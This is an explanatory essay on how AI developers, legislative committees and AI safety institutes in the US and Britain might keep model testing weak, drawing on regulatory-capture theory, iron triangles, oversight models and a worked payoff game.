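# Regulatory capture and weak oversight in AI safety institutes

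## What is an AI safety institute, and what does it mean to capture one?

An AI safety institute is a government body that evaluates advanced general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. It usually has no power to compel or punish anyone. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is a directorate of the government's science department and describes itself as the first state-backed organisation devoted to making advanced AI safe.

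The American counterpart began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency of the Commerce Department. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. Because of these name changes, "the US institute" and "the British institute" are clearer labels. The European Union's AI Office differs from both because it enforces a statute.

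Legislative committees oversee the institutes. In the US, the House Science Committee drafts the law that would define the institute's job. In June 2026 it advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to establish the institute in law, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The House Appropriations Committee limits spending under such a bill. In the UK, the Commons Business and Trade Committee can question the institute's officials but does not set their budget.

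Developers are the companies that train the models. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the US institute in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

### One evaluation, from access to report

A developer voluntarily agrees to let the institute's staff run a model for evaluation, often before the public can use it. The developer may narrow or withdraw that access.

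The staff also need something to test the model on, and building it can take longer than running the test. The British institute spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, which simulates the computer network of an invented company that produces sensitive commercial research. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, completed the attack on this network in late 2026. Nobody defended the network, and the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks were off. GPT-6.2 Astra finished in just over five hours without human help.

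Evaluators have to use judgement to turn a run like that into a finding. They limit how many tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) a model may use on a task, and the limit affects its score. When the AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it allowed 100 million tokens and found that performance was still rising at that limit. The model also failed Cooling Tower, a simulation built around industrial control equipment, but the institute warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck in the simulation's ordinary IT sections.

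The last step is to report the results. The British institute published the Zero Energy result in a blog post on 1 December 2026 and told readers to treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling". Developers may also receive private advice. Under the 2024 agreements, NIST planned for the US institute to give OpenAI and Anthropic feedback on possible safety improvements.

The institute's formal role stops there. It cannot block a release, order a repair or fine anyone. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published by Transformer, notes that nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to listen to the US institute. Transformer is a news outlet whose main funder, the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving, takes an interest in AI policy. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The US institute had apparently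 run tests days earlier, but according to Transformer the results had little influence on the decision. The British institute also lacks direct regulatory powers, although Transformer judges that it has more influence within its own government.

The Associated Press drew a comparison with car safety in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the data and then sets national standards. An AI safety institute can only run tests, and it needs developers to give it access to their models.

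The British institute's access to new models was interrupted in September 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it access. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of the Business and Trade Committee that no organisation outside the United States had received the model. Later that month, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back further models from the British until American officials had tested them. In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But he cautioned in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" must be "clear-eyed about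 the permanence of any outcome".

### Regulatory capture

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss defined capture strictly in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), which they edited. Under their definition, an industry captures regulation when it deliberately and repeatedly turns the law or its application away from the public interest and towards its own. This excludes a single favour, a bad rule that the industry never sought, and a rule that serves both the industry and the public.

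The book's editors concede in a footnote that probably no case satisfies their definition without controversy, as Wallach's review, *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, points out. The editors think the Civil Aeronautics Board of the early 1970s, which regulated American airlines, comes closest.

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) offers a lighter test, made for AI policy. It counts a case as capture only if a policy outcome goes against the public interest and industry influence on policymakers brought that outcome about. If OpenAI persuaded the British institute to lengthen a test, and the longer test gave a more accurate result, that influence would not be capture because the outcome would not harm the public interest. If the institute missed a dangerous capability because its staff had built the test badly, that would not be capture either, because industry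 influence would not have caused the failure.

The two-part test requires neither repetition nor proof of intent, so a single law that lobbyists had gutted could count as capture. This suits institutes only a few years old, whose records are too short to show much of a pattern, but it also makes the accusation easier to make carelessly. Applying the test still requires defining the public interest, which is difficult when 17 interviews with AI policy experts produced 14 different goals for regulation. A critic who wants institutes to slow releases and one who wants them to speed innovation could disagree about whether the same decision shows capture.

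Capture can make rules stricter or looser. In entry-barrier capture, the industry obtains strict rules that protect established firms from competitors. Wallach suggests that this may explain why the cigarette maker Philip Morris lobbied in the 2000s for regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), since new rules would have made it harder for new rivals to compete. Corrosive capture weakens rules or their enforcement. The FDA may be an example of this too. Carpenter argues that the agency's reliance on fees from drug companies let the industry shape the debate about drug regulation, which led to hurried and lax reviews.

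An AI licence that only the largest developers could afford would be an entry barrier, while a testing duty with a threshold so high that no model met it would be corrosive. Wei and colleagues observe that most commentators on AI use "regulatory capture" only for the entry-barrier kind. This usage doesn't match the modern literature. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the conclusion to their book, Moss and Carpenter judge that pressure to shrink regulation is now probably much more common than pressure to expand it. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner instead concluded from the same change that perhaps the term should be retired, because firms that merely want cheaper compliance are not taking control of regulation.

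Capture can also be weak or strong. Weak capture leaves regulation less useful than it could be but still worth having, while strong capture makes it harmful on balance. Moss and Carpenter express this using B for the benefits of a regulation, K for its costs and C for the loss due to capture. Without capture, the regulation is worth having if B − K reaches a cutoff η, which is zero in the simplest case. Capture is strong once B − K − C falls below η, so the tipping point is C′ = B − (η + K). With invented figures of 10 for benefits, 4 for costs and zero for the cutoff, the tipping point is 6, so a loss of 3 is weak capture and a loss of 7 is strong. Even a small loss can be strong capture if the regulation was barely worth having before it.

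A drug regulator is weakly captured if it hurries its reviews under industry pressure but still keeps enough bad medicines off the market to justify its existence. The Civil Aeronautics Board may have been strongly captured. Its rules restrained competition between airlines, and Wallach reports a consensus that the public gained when reformers dismantled them, though Carpenter and Moss found capture hard to prove even in this case. Only strong capture justifies abolishing an agency rather than repairing it.

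Even an institute that costs only a few million dollars a year can do net harm if its results create misplaced trust. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* presents the company's work with two institutes as a way to "build public trust and confidence in advanced AI systems". Everyone gains if honest tests earn that trust. But if a developer had softened the tests, people would rely on a model they might otherwise have treated with caution, which could be worse than having no test.

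Capture can happen without a bargain, when officials come to share an industry's outlook because they identify with its people, defer to their status or know them socially. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this "cultural capture". Such officials may sincerely believe they are serving the public. Kwak accepts that cultural capture may not meet Carpenter and Moss's definition, which requires intent.

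### Capturing a body that regulates nothing

Read literally, the definition cannot apply to the US or British institute, because it concerns regulation "in law or application" and neither institute makes or enforces binding rules. Wei and colleagues use a broader framework, which covers the institutional structure of regulation as well as its content and enforcement, and counts legislators and White House staff among the policymakers whom an industry may influence. On that wider reading, an industry could benefit from capturing an institute's findings, its agenda, its decisions to stay silent and its future powers.

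An institute's findings are open to influence because they depend on testing choices that few outsiders can check. The same model can look less dangerous if testers give it a smaller token budget or leave its safeguards on.

An institute's agenda determines which risks it officially measures. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* directs the US institute to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to study adversaries' systems. This focus may simply reflect the administration's priorities, but a developer that could influence the choice of risks would have little need to dispute individual results.

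Withholding an assessment can protect a developer as well as publishing a favourable one does, and it leaves critics less to examine. Transformer reported that the administration stopped the US institute from publishing its model assessments in June 2026. Whether this had anything to do with capture depends on who wanted the assessments withheld and why.

A draft bill in Congress by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, the Great American AI Act, would have the institute license and oversee independent verification organisations, private bodies that audit developers. Developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. If industry shaped a bill like this against the public interest, it would have captured a regulator before the regulator existed, by influencing legislators rather than the institute's staff.

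### Developers as clients

In political science, an agency's clientele is the organised groups it deals with regularly and relies on for information, cooperation or political support. AI developers fit this description well. They hold the models, so without their cooperation an institute can test little except systems already open to the public. They can also offer political support. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the US institute more money and backing, according to the Associated Press.

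In the US institute's official mission, NIST calls it "industry's primary point of contact" in the federal government for testing and collaborative research on commercial systems. Its staff are to help industry develop voluntary standards and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Organizations that crash-test cars do not usually also defend carmakers against foreign regulation. Britain's AI Security Institute also has partnerships with industry, and lists agreements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft alongside its critical evaluations of developers' models.

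AI safety institutes depend on developers for access to models, not for funding. Public money funds the US institute, whereas drug companies pay fees to the FDA. The need for access creates an opening for capture, but a tester can rely on a company's goodwill and still publish results that the company dislikes.

### What is not capture

Ordinary consultation with industry is not capture. NIST runs an AI consortium of about 280 members, including companies and universities, that advises on how to measure AI systems. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* notes that NIST has not made the group's meetings or accomplishments public, a fair complaint about transparency. But companies know things about their models that officials need to learn, and Wei and colleagues consider some industry participation both inevitable and desirable.

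A shortage of money or legal power is evidence of capture only if industry helped cause it. The Associated Press puts the US institute's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer counts roughly $15 million for 2026 because it includes half of a two-year loan. On either figure, the institute could struggle to test every important model even if no developer had ever lobbied Congress. An institute's designers may also have chosen not to give it the power to demand models for reasons unrelated to industry pressure, such as speed or uncertainty about what to regulate.

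Control by elected politicians is the hardest case to distinguish from capture. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer studied the American mine safety agency, which critics had long called captured. They found that enforcement shifted with the party in power and with public attention to accidents, and described the lenient periods as "electorally sanctioned pro-business government". The US institute faces direct political control. In *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, published in October 2026, CNA relayed a report that three of the institute's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to two presidential advisers.

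A president who silences the institute because he promised voters rapid AI development is exercising political control, even if the decision is unwise. His action meets both parts of the test for capture if he silences it because developers asked him to and the public is worse off as a result.

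## How can an agency, a legislative committee and an industry keep oversight weak together?

The agency that tests a developer's AI models, the legislators who oversee the agency and the developer itself can each have separate reasons to prefer mild oversight. Each can also reward the other two for going along, so the developer may get lenient testing without asking for it. Political scientists call a stable alliance of this kind, whose members settle policy largely among themselves, a subgovernment or an iron triangle. The idea grew out of studies of American farm, water and public works programmes. The standard example was the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and dredges harbours, and scholars have described atomic energy in the same way.

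### What each side gives the others

The committee gives the agency money, legal powers and protection. Barry Weingast and Mark Moran, in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982), describe how congressional subcommittees steer larger budgets to agencies that serve their members' constituents. In return, the agency gives legislators achievements to take credit for. They quote Morris Fiorina, who adds that officials take most of the bad publicity when a programme fails, and that legislators shelter them in exchange. The chair of the House Science Committee could shelter the US institute by writing it into law, so that a later administration could not simply close it. The institute could then give the chair a well-publicised test result to take credit for.

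Industry gives the committee campaign donations, information and jobs in members' districts. A data centre that employs 300 people gives the local representative a reason to listen to its owner, even if the owner has donated nothing. Information can matter as much as money, because a committee with few technical staff may have to ask developers how a proposed testing rule would work. In return, the committee gives industry helpful laws and an early hearing. According to Auburn University's glossary entry *Iron triangles*, the government consults these groups and takes care to placate them when new laws, rules or appointments affect their interests.

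The agency gives the industry mild rules and legitimacy. A developer benefits from being able to tell customers that the government has tested its model, even if the test was easy. In return, the industry gives the agency information and cooperation, and supports it when the committee considers the agency's budget. AI safety institutes need this exchange more than most agencies do because they rely on developers for access.

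An agency, a committee and an industry can weaken oversight together without conspiring. Suppose an official at an institute drops a difficult test because the developer says it would delay access by two months. A representative on the committee doesn't ask about the missing test, because nobody has complained and the developer is hiring in her district. The developer's lobbyist then praises the institute at a budget meeting for being easy to work with. Nobody has broken a rule, and each of the three could defend what they did, but the public is left with weaker testing. If the dropped test would have found something important, the case could satisfy Wei and colleagues' two-part test for capture, though it may fail Carpenter and Moss's stricter definition because nobody intended the result.

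The triangle fits Congress better than Britain. House of Commons select committees can question officials but do not set the British institute's budget, so an alliance there would probably have to work through ministers.

### Are the triangles really closed?

The best-known objection to subgovernment theory is that too many people now take part in policy for three partners to control it. In *Issue Networks and the Executive Establishment* (1978), Hugh Heclo called the iron triangle "not so much wrong as it is disastrously incomplete". Alongside the triangles he saw "issue networks", loose groups of people who know a subject well and care about it. Participants come and go, many have no money at stake, and nobody is in charge.

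Heclo's main example was President Carter's energy plan. Experts with ties to conservation groups drafted it and largely bypassed the economists, which led to last-minute amendments. Once the plan reached Congress, tax reformers, nuclear specialists and civil rights groups interested in jobs joined the argument. The dispute was more than a contest between oil companies and consumers, and nobody could unite the groups into a coalition.

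Heclo thought that networks lay on top of subgovernments rather than replacing them, and sometimes broke into them, as when social security became controversial after a small circle had quietly managed it for a generation. AI policy may have both layers. Academics, security officials, campaigners and rival companies argue in public about whether to regulate AI at all, while a few engineers at an institute and a developer may settle how many tokens a model gets in a test. Public debate about AI is therefore poor evidence that outsiders influence the tests.

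Networks also offer an alternative to industry capture as an explanation of weak oversight. Heclo observed that networks reward people for challenging accepted wisdom, and that a new study can always reopen a question. If experts cannot agree on which capabilities are dangerous, legislators may put off giving an institute any powers.

### Waiting for someone to complain

Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz argued in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984) that a committee holding few hearings may be using a method of oversight that takes less time and effort, rather than neglecting its job. They compared two kinds of oversight. In a "police patrol", legislators inspect samples of an agency's work on their own initiative. With a "fire alarm", they set up procedures that let citizens and interest groups find out what an agency is doing and complain about it, and step in only when someone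 does.

Legislators save a lot of work when they rely on "fire alarms", which are complaints from other people who watch officials for them. Fire alarms can also deter misconduct, since an official who expects a complaint has a reason to behave. A legislature that waits passively for alarms has not necessarily given up on oversight, as Charles Cameron and Sanford Gordon explain in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (2021).

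People have to notice a harm before they can complain to a legislator about it. Residents can see that a factory has turned their river brown and call their representative. Victims of a cyberattack are much less likely to find out that an institute missed a model's skill at hacking because it tested the model with too small a token budget. A hospital whose computers are attacked a year later may not know that the attacker used an AI model, let alone that a longer test would have revealed the danger.

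A developer will notice immediately if a test makes its model look worse than it is. Cameron and Gordon discuss a model by the economist Canice Prendergast in which an agency's clients complain when officials wrongly refuse them something but keep quiet when officials wrongly grant it. They compare the clients to students, who complain about unexpectedly low grades but not unexpectedly high ones. A committee that relied on developers to alert it to problems would hear about every test that was too harsh and none that were too easy. If it responded to each complaint in good faith, it would gradually push the institute towards leniency.

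Organised groups have other advantages. Kathleen Bawn's *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions* (1994) discusses a model by Arthur Lupia and McCubbins in which an organised group already understands what an agency is proposing, while an unorganised one must spend resources to find out. The organised group also expects to deal with Congress again, so it has something to lose if it is caught lying, which makes its reports easier to believe. A developer would thus need fewer resources than the public to complain about an institute, and its complaint might carry more weight, even though it has an obvious interest in the result.

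Campaign groups and journalists can raise the alarm on the public's behalf, but only where they exist and have something to examine. Miriam Seifter (2018) found that American state agencies often escape this scrutiny because they are less transparent than federal ones and attract fewer watchdog groups and reporters. AI safety institutes get more press attention than most state agencies do. But the US institute stopped publishing its assessments in June 2026, and reporters cannot criticise assessments they have never seen. Watchdogs can also lose influence by objecting too often. Cameron and Gordon describe a study of courts in which judges who raised the alarm over every small deviation risked being ignored, and a campaign group that condemned every new model could be ignored too.

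Even an accurate and well-publicized complaint does nothing unless a legislator responds. Hall and Miler (2008) point out that scholars have studied the procedures for controlling agencies much more than individual legislators' decisions to intervene. According to MacDonald and McGrath (2016), one motive for intervening is to make committees look good to interest groups and constituents. A legislator gains little by taking up a few worried researchers' complaint against a large local employer.

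McCubbins and Schwartz's argument works well for harms that voters can see and trace to an agency. It is much less reassuring for an AI safety institute, where a legislative committee could be quiet because the tests are good or because nobody outside the institute can tell whether they are.

### Does the agency follow the committee?

Weingast and Moran proposed another explanation, that committees may rarely punish agencies because agencies already do what the committees want. Committees influence budgets and appointments, their staff keep in touch with officials informally, and they hold hearings and investigations in reserve as a "club behind the door". Committees need to use this threat less often when it works well, so a lack of hearings is consistent both with an agency that nobody controls and with one that its committee controls completely.

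To tell these apart, they studied the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer protection law. In the 1970s the FTC took on oil companies, cereal makers, used-car dealers and television advertising aimed at children. Congress turned against the agency in 1979, and over the next two years Congress halted the advertising rules and the most controversial investigations. Most commentators concluded that Congress had finally reined in a runaway agency.

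Weingast and Moran argued that the committee had changed, not the agency. Many of the rules Congress attacked in 1979 had originated in senators' requests, and as late as 1977 Congress was criticizing the FTC for moving too slowly. After the 1976 election, the Senate subcommittee that oversaw the FTC shrank from fourteen members to six, and only two of the six had served on it before.

They measured the change with scores from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal campaign group that rates legislators by their votes. These scores alone correctly predicted 82% of individual senators' votes on FTC issues. Between 1977 and 1979 the subcommittee's average score fell from 57 to 26, while the whole Senate's fell only from 46 to 38. The FTC had cases under way that it could not drop immediately, and its new chairman had been chief of staff to the full committee under the old leadership.

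The statistical test examined the FTC's choice of cases from 1964 to 1976. When the subcommittee was more liberal, the FTC brought a larger share of its cases under the Truth-in-Lending Act, a newer consumer law, and a smaller share under older laws such as the Robinson-Patman Act, which protects small businesses. The academic version of the study, *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control* (1983), became a founding text of the "congressional dominance" school.

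If the argument is right, a lax agency may be obeying its committee rather than evading it, and giving that committee more power over the agency would make matters worse. Weingast and Moran thought the main problem was committees that did not represent Congress as a whole. The arrangement need not favour industry, since for a decade the same relationship between the FTC and its committee produced unusually strict regulation.

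The political scientist Terry Moe attacked this argument in 1987, writing that the theory "offers little more than an assertion" about the power of legislative rewards and punishments (quoted in Pamela Ban and Seth Hill's *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight*, 2025). Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of anonymous student notes on his article, outlines his objections. Agencies answer to the White House and other parts of Congress as well as to one committee, and the president chooses their leaders. New laws are hard to pass, so the threat of one is weak. A budget cut is a poor way to punish an agency for doing too little. If the House Appropriations Committee thought the US institute's tests were too soft and halved the institute's budget, the institute would probably run fewer tests rather than tougher ones.

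Moe also disputed the history. According to the notes, politicians had for years found jobs for their supporters at the FTC, until a critical report by the campaigner Ralph Nader forced a change. President Nixon then appointed two successive chairmen who dismissed those employees and turned the FTC into an active consumer agency, while many in Congress resisted. If this account is right, Weingast and Moran credited the subcommittee with changes that began in the White House.

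Ban and Hill offer newer evidence from a study of improper payments, which nearly everyone in Congress wants to reduce. These payments, such as benefits paid to people who do not qualify, cost the federal government $247 billion in the 2022 fiscal year. When an agency's officials had to testify about the problem, its rate of improper payments fell in later years, but the average effect was only about a tenth of the 1% annual fall that the government's budget office has called a success. Across the programmes that had to audit their payments, the average rate rose from 4.0% in 2005 to 5.9% in 2021.

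Ban and Hill measured what an additional hearing achieves, not the effect of knowing that Congress could hold one at any time, so their results don't refute Weingast and Moran. Agencies that want to please Congress may also fail to cut improper payments because their computer systems are bad. Still, the study suggests that a committee that sincerely wants better performance can struggle to get it.

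Congress can stop an agency more easily than it can make one perform well, and for weak oversight this matters more than the dispute over who controls the agency. Congress halted the FTC's advertising rules within two years, yet two decades of pressure have not fixed improper payments. A committee that wants an AI safety institute to do little may only have to leave it without money or legal powers. Rigorous testing requires money, a statute, capable staff and the cooperation of developers, only some of which the committee controls.

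### Long calm and sudden change

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones tried to explain why policy in many areas barely moves for decades and then changes very quickly. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), they described "policy monopolies", in which a small group of officials and interest groups controls both an issue and how other people think about it. As long as outsiders see the issue as technical and well managed, they leave it to the specialists.

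The monopoly weakens when someone persuades a new audience to see the issue differently. Opponents who lose in one committee can take their case to another committee, a court or a state government. Each new participant attracts more attention, which attracts more participants, and the old arrangement can collapse within a few years. The leading example in this research is American civilian nuclear power, which the public first saw as a symbol of progress and later as a dangerous industry.

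An AI institute's tests could go through the same change. As long as officials describe them as measurement science, few legislators outside the science committee have reason to take an interest. If a model that had passed the institute's tests helped someone shut down a city's water supply, the committees for security, infrastructure and consumer protection might all demand a say.

Baumgartner and Jones explain the pattern better than they predict its timing. A long calm is weak evidence of capture, because a regulator that does its job well can also be left alone for decades.

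### A worked example

A simple game with invented numbers illustrates how weak oversight can last without any agreement, and why it can end abruptly. An agency, a committee and an industry each choose to be strict or lax. A strict agency runs hard tests, a strict committee demands them and defends the agency, and a strict industry cooperates with the tests. A lax actor earns 3 points for each other actor that is lax, and a strict actor earns 2 points for each other actor that is strict.

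| What the other two choose | Payoff from being lax | Payoff from being strict |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both lax | 6 | 0 |
| One lax, one strict | 3 | 2 |
| Both strict | 0 | 4 |

If all three are lax, each earns 6. If only the agency became strict, it would earn 0, because developers would withhold their models and the committee would not defend it. So a reforming director would fail even if she were brave and competent. Her reform would also leave the committee and the industry with 3 each instead of 6, giving both a reason to want her gone.

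The arrangement in which all three are strict is also stable, because each earns 4 and an actor that became lax alone would fall to 0. The table leaves out the public, which may be much better off under strict oversight but does not choose a strategy.

Now suppose a disaster angers voters, and their anger adds *s* points to each actor's payoff from being strict. When the other two are lax, an actor earns 6 from being lax and only *s* from being strict, so it will switch only if *s* is greater than 6. If *s* is 5, nobody switches, but if it is 7, all three do. They stay strict after the anger fades, because each then earns 4 from being strict and would earn 0 from being lax alone.

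Anger that reaches only one actor achieves less. If a shock of 7 hits the committee alone, the committee becomes strict, but the agency stays lax because it still earns 3 from being lax and only 2 from being strict. The committee becomes lax again once voters lose interest. If the agency also feels pressure above 1, it becomes strict too. The industry then faces two strict partners and follows without any pressure.

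A smaller shock would be enough if all three could commit to becoming strict together. Each would then compare 4 + *s* with 6, so any shock above 2 would make the switch worthwhile. A law that funds the agency, requires developers to cooperate and obliges the committee to review the results could commit them in this way. But all three do better when all are lax than when all are strict, so they could also gain by agreeing to relax together once the anger had faded.

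The weakest assumption is that an industry acts as one player. Bawn's examples of groups on opposite sides of a regulatory decision include existing firms and newcomers who want to compete with them. Suppose the leading AI developer has already paid for strong safeguards and would gain 7 points if its rivals had to do the same. If it speaks for the industry, the industry supports strict oversight even without a disaster, and slight pressure on either the committee or the agency leads both to do the same. The new rules might protect the public, or they might mainly protect the leading developer from competition, which would be entry-barrier capture.

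Rival developers can also act as fire alarms. If an institute gave OpenAI an easier test than Anthropic, Anthropic would have both the expertise to notice and a reason to complain. Neither company would have the same reason to complain if the institute gave both an equally easy test.

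## How can a developer influence the institute that tests its models?

A developer can get gentler treatment from an institute without bribing anyone. In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, Laffont and Tirole (1988) call cash bribes feasible but uncommon, and list subtler ways for a regulated company to reward officials: offering them jobs later, building personal relationships with them, not criticising their agency in public, and helping politicians with influence over the agency. An AI developer can also grant or withhold access to its models.

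A developer can influence an institute through four channels: access and information, officials' career prospects, a shared outlook, and the institute's need for a cooperative record to justify its budget. A shared outlook works without any exchange of favors. The other three depend on whether an official gains more from silence than from reporting what she knows, a choice Laffont and Tirole modeled.

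### When silence pays

The model has a firm, an agency and Congress. The firm is a monopoly, such as an electricity supplier, and Congress pays its costs. Only the firm knows for certain whether its technology is cheap or expensive to run, so a firm with cheap technology can collect more than it needs. The agency sometimes finds proof of which it is. It cannot fake proof, but it can hide what it found and tell Congress it found nothing.

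If an honest report would cost the firm S, the firm would spend up to S on favours to prevent it. A favour that costs the firm S is worth only kS to the official, where k is below 1, because she would rather have cash than expensive dinners and may dislike betraying the public. She reports the truth only if her reward for reporting, R, is at least kS.

Suppose an evaluator at an AI safety institute discovers that a simple trick defeats a model's safeguards. Reporting it would delay the model's release and cost the developer $1 million (S). If k is 0.2, the largest favour the developer would offer is worth $200,000 to her. If she expects only a promotion worth $50,000 for reporting the flaw, the developer could do her a favour that costs it $500,000 and is worth $100,000 to her, and both would be better off than if she reported it. A reward of $200,000 for reporting would prevent this, as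 would a fall in S to $250,000 or in k to 0.05.

The risk of exposure also discourages silence. If someone discovers the hidden result with probability q, and discovery costs the evaluator a penalty P, she reports when R + qP is at least kS. (Laffont and Tirole already count the risk of legal sanctions among the reasons why k is low, so k here covers only the other losses to avoid counting that risk twice.) Suppose discovery would cost her $1 million in earnings and reputation. A 10% chance of discovery adds $100,000 to the $50,000 promotion, but the total is still less than the $200,000 value of kS, so she stays silent. She reports if the chance is 15% or higher.

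Exposure depends on someone being able to examine the institute's work. In a companion paper, *The Politics of Government Decision Making: Regulatory Institutions* (1988), Laffont and Tirole consider a regulator who may side with industry, and public hearings where advocacy groups can challenge a proposed rule. If an institute publishes neither its results nor its methods, such groups have little to challenge, which keeps q, the probability of exposure, low.

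Laffont and Tirole propose paying the agency for reporting and reducing what the firm gains from the agency's silence. In their model, Congress does the second by changing the firm's contract, and accepts that the firm will then try less hard to cut costs. A developer has fairly little to gain from an AI safety institute's silence, because the institute cannot block a release and a bad report mainly harms the developer's reputation. If Congress let the institute block releases, that gain could rise to the whole profit from a launch. The power might be worth having, but it would also give developers a much stronger reason to influence the people who used it.

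In the model, only groups that gain from Congress's ignorance can buy influence, because an official can withhold evidence but can't fabricate it. According to the abstract of the published article (1991), a group has more power when its interest lies in "inefficient rather than efficient regulation". Consumers want the truth to come out, so they have no influence. Environmentalists have some, because a badly informed Congress orders less production and therefore less pollution. They and the firm both benefit from silence, although they are supposed to be opponents. Similarly, a campaign group that wanted to stop an AI release could gain if an institute kept quiet about a reassuring result.

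Laffont and Tirole's model assumes that Congress wants the truth, which they admit is an oversimplification. They suggest that the "agency" could instead stand for an alliance between an agency and its oversight committee, with the rest of the legislature trying to monitor both. On that reading, the people who reward the evaluator for honesty may be people who would rather not hear the result.

### Access and information

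A developer can give an institute early access to a model, a version with its safeguards switched off, technical documents and engineers who answer questions. In return, the developer may get a narrower test, softer wording or a finding that stays private. It doesn't have to demand any of this, because an institute's director who hopes to test its next model has a reason to avoid a public dispute over the current one.

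When the favour is continued access, S is still what the developer would lose from a bad finding. This loss is probably greatest just before a launch, when even a short delay could let a rival release first. The value of k depends on how badly the official needs the access. A developer may need only to use some staff time and accept a security risk to provide early access, while an institute without it may have nothing new to test. For a director whose reputation depends on the institute, k could exceed 1, contrary to Laffont and Tirole's assumption. For a junior evaluator who could move to another project, k would be much lower.

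Even an institute with full access to a model knows less about it than the company that trained it. Wei and colleagues use the term "information management" for sharing information selectively, withholding it, or using it to mislead officials. Experts raised this in nine of the team's 17 interviews. A company can also send officials more material than they can read.

A developer can influence an institute's findings without anyone acting dishonestly. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that regulators find it hard not to defer to the expertise of the firms they regulate. Suppose an institute finds that a model answers 60% of a set of difficult virology questions. The developer replies that the questions had leaked into the training data, so the model was repeating answers it had already seen. The institute cannot check this without the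 training data, which only the developer has. The developer may be right, in which case dropping the finding would correct an error. But developers have little reason to dispute results that flatter them, so the errors that remain will tend to be in their favour.

A developer's threat to withdraw access to its models gives it little influence over an institute if carrying out the threat would hurt the developer too much. A company that shut an institute out would lose the testers' advice and the right to tell customers that the government had tested its model. It might also annoy a government that buys its products. Once a model is on public sale, the institute can test it like any other customer, although probably with the safeguards on. An institute that can test six companies' models also risks less by offending one of them than an institute that has access to only two.

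### The prospect of a job

Movement between an agency and the industry it oversees is hard to avoid in a technical field. *Both eyes open* (2023), a paper on markets for private AI regulators, observes that people qualified to work in an industry often also have the qualifications and contacts to work for its regulator. An institute that refused to hire anyone a developer might want would struggle to find competent staff.

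When the favour is a later job, k depends on the difference in pay, the wait, and how much the official's conduct changes her chance of an offer. Suppose a job at a developer would pay an evaluator $200,000 a year more than the institute does, for five years. If keeping quiet about a flaw raises her chance of getting that job by five percentage points, her silence is worth an expected $50,000 to her. She also has to trust the developer to reward her, though it has promised her nothing and could not safely put a promise in writing. The favour may still cost the developer little, because it gets a skilled employee in return for the salary.

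The usual theory of the revolving door predicts that officials will be lenient towards companies that might later hire them. Laffont and Tirole quote J. Ronald Fox, a former US assistant secretary of defence, on military officers who manage contracts with arms companies. Fox thought an officer who controlled contractors too firmly could damage his chance of a second career, because the companies offered jobs to officers who had shown that they appreciated industry's problems. They also quote the New York Bar, a lawyers' association, which thought the greatest risk arose while officials were still in government and less willing to enforce policy aggressively. A rule that only restricts what officials do after they leave may therefore come too late.

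The opposite theory predicts that officials who hope for industry jobs will be stricter, because they can prove their ability to employers by finding problems that others missed. An evaluator who devises a new way to defeat a model's safeguards shows every developer that she would be useful on its security team. If she overlooks the weakness to be polite, she looks either compliant or incompetent. Under this theory, the prospect of an industry job also helps the institute recruit, since ambitious people will accept a government salary for a few years if the work builds their reputation.

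Both theories assume that officials care about their next job, but they disagree about what employers reward. A developer that hires former officials for their government contacts has reason to prefer those who were pleasant to deal with. A developer that hires researchers to strengthen its safeguards should care more about what they found in testing. An institute's managers could therefore be lenient with developers while its engineers are strict. Studies of older agencies have tried to measure which effect is stronger.

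A ban on publication also removes part of an evaluator's career reward for being strict, while leaving the reward for being lenient intact. If an institute publishes its evaluators' findings, rival developers, universities and security companies can see who is good at the work. If it sends the findings only to the developer concerned, the main audience for an evaluator's skill is the company her findings have embarrassed.

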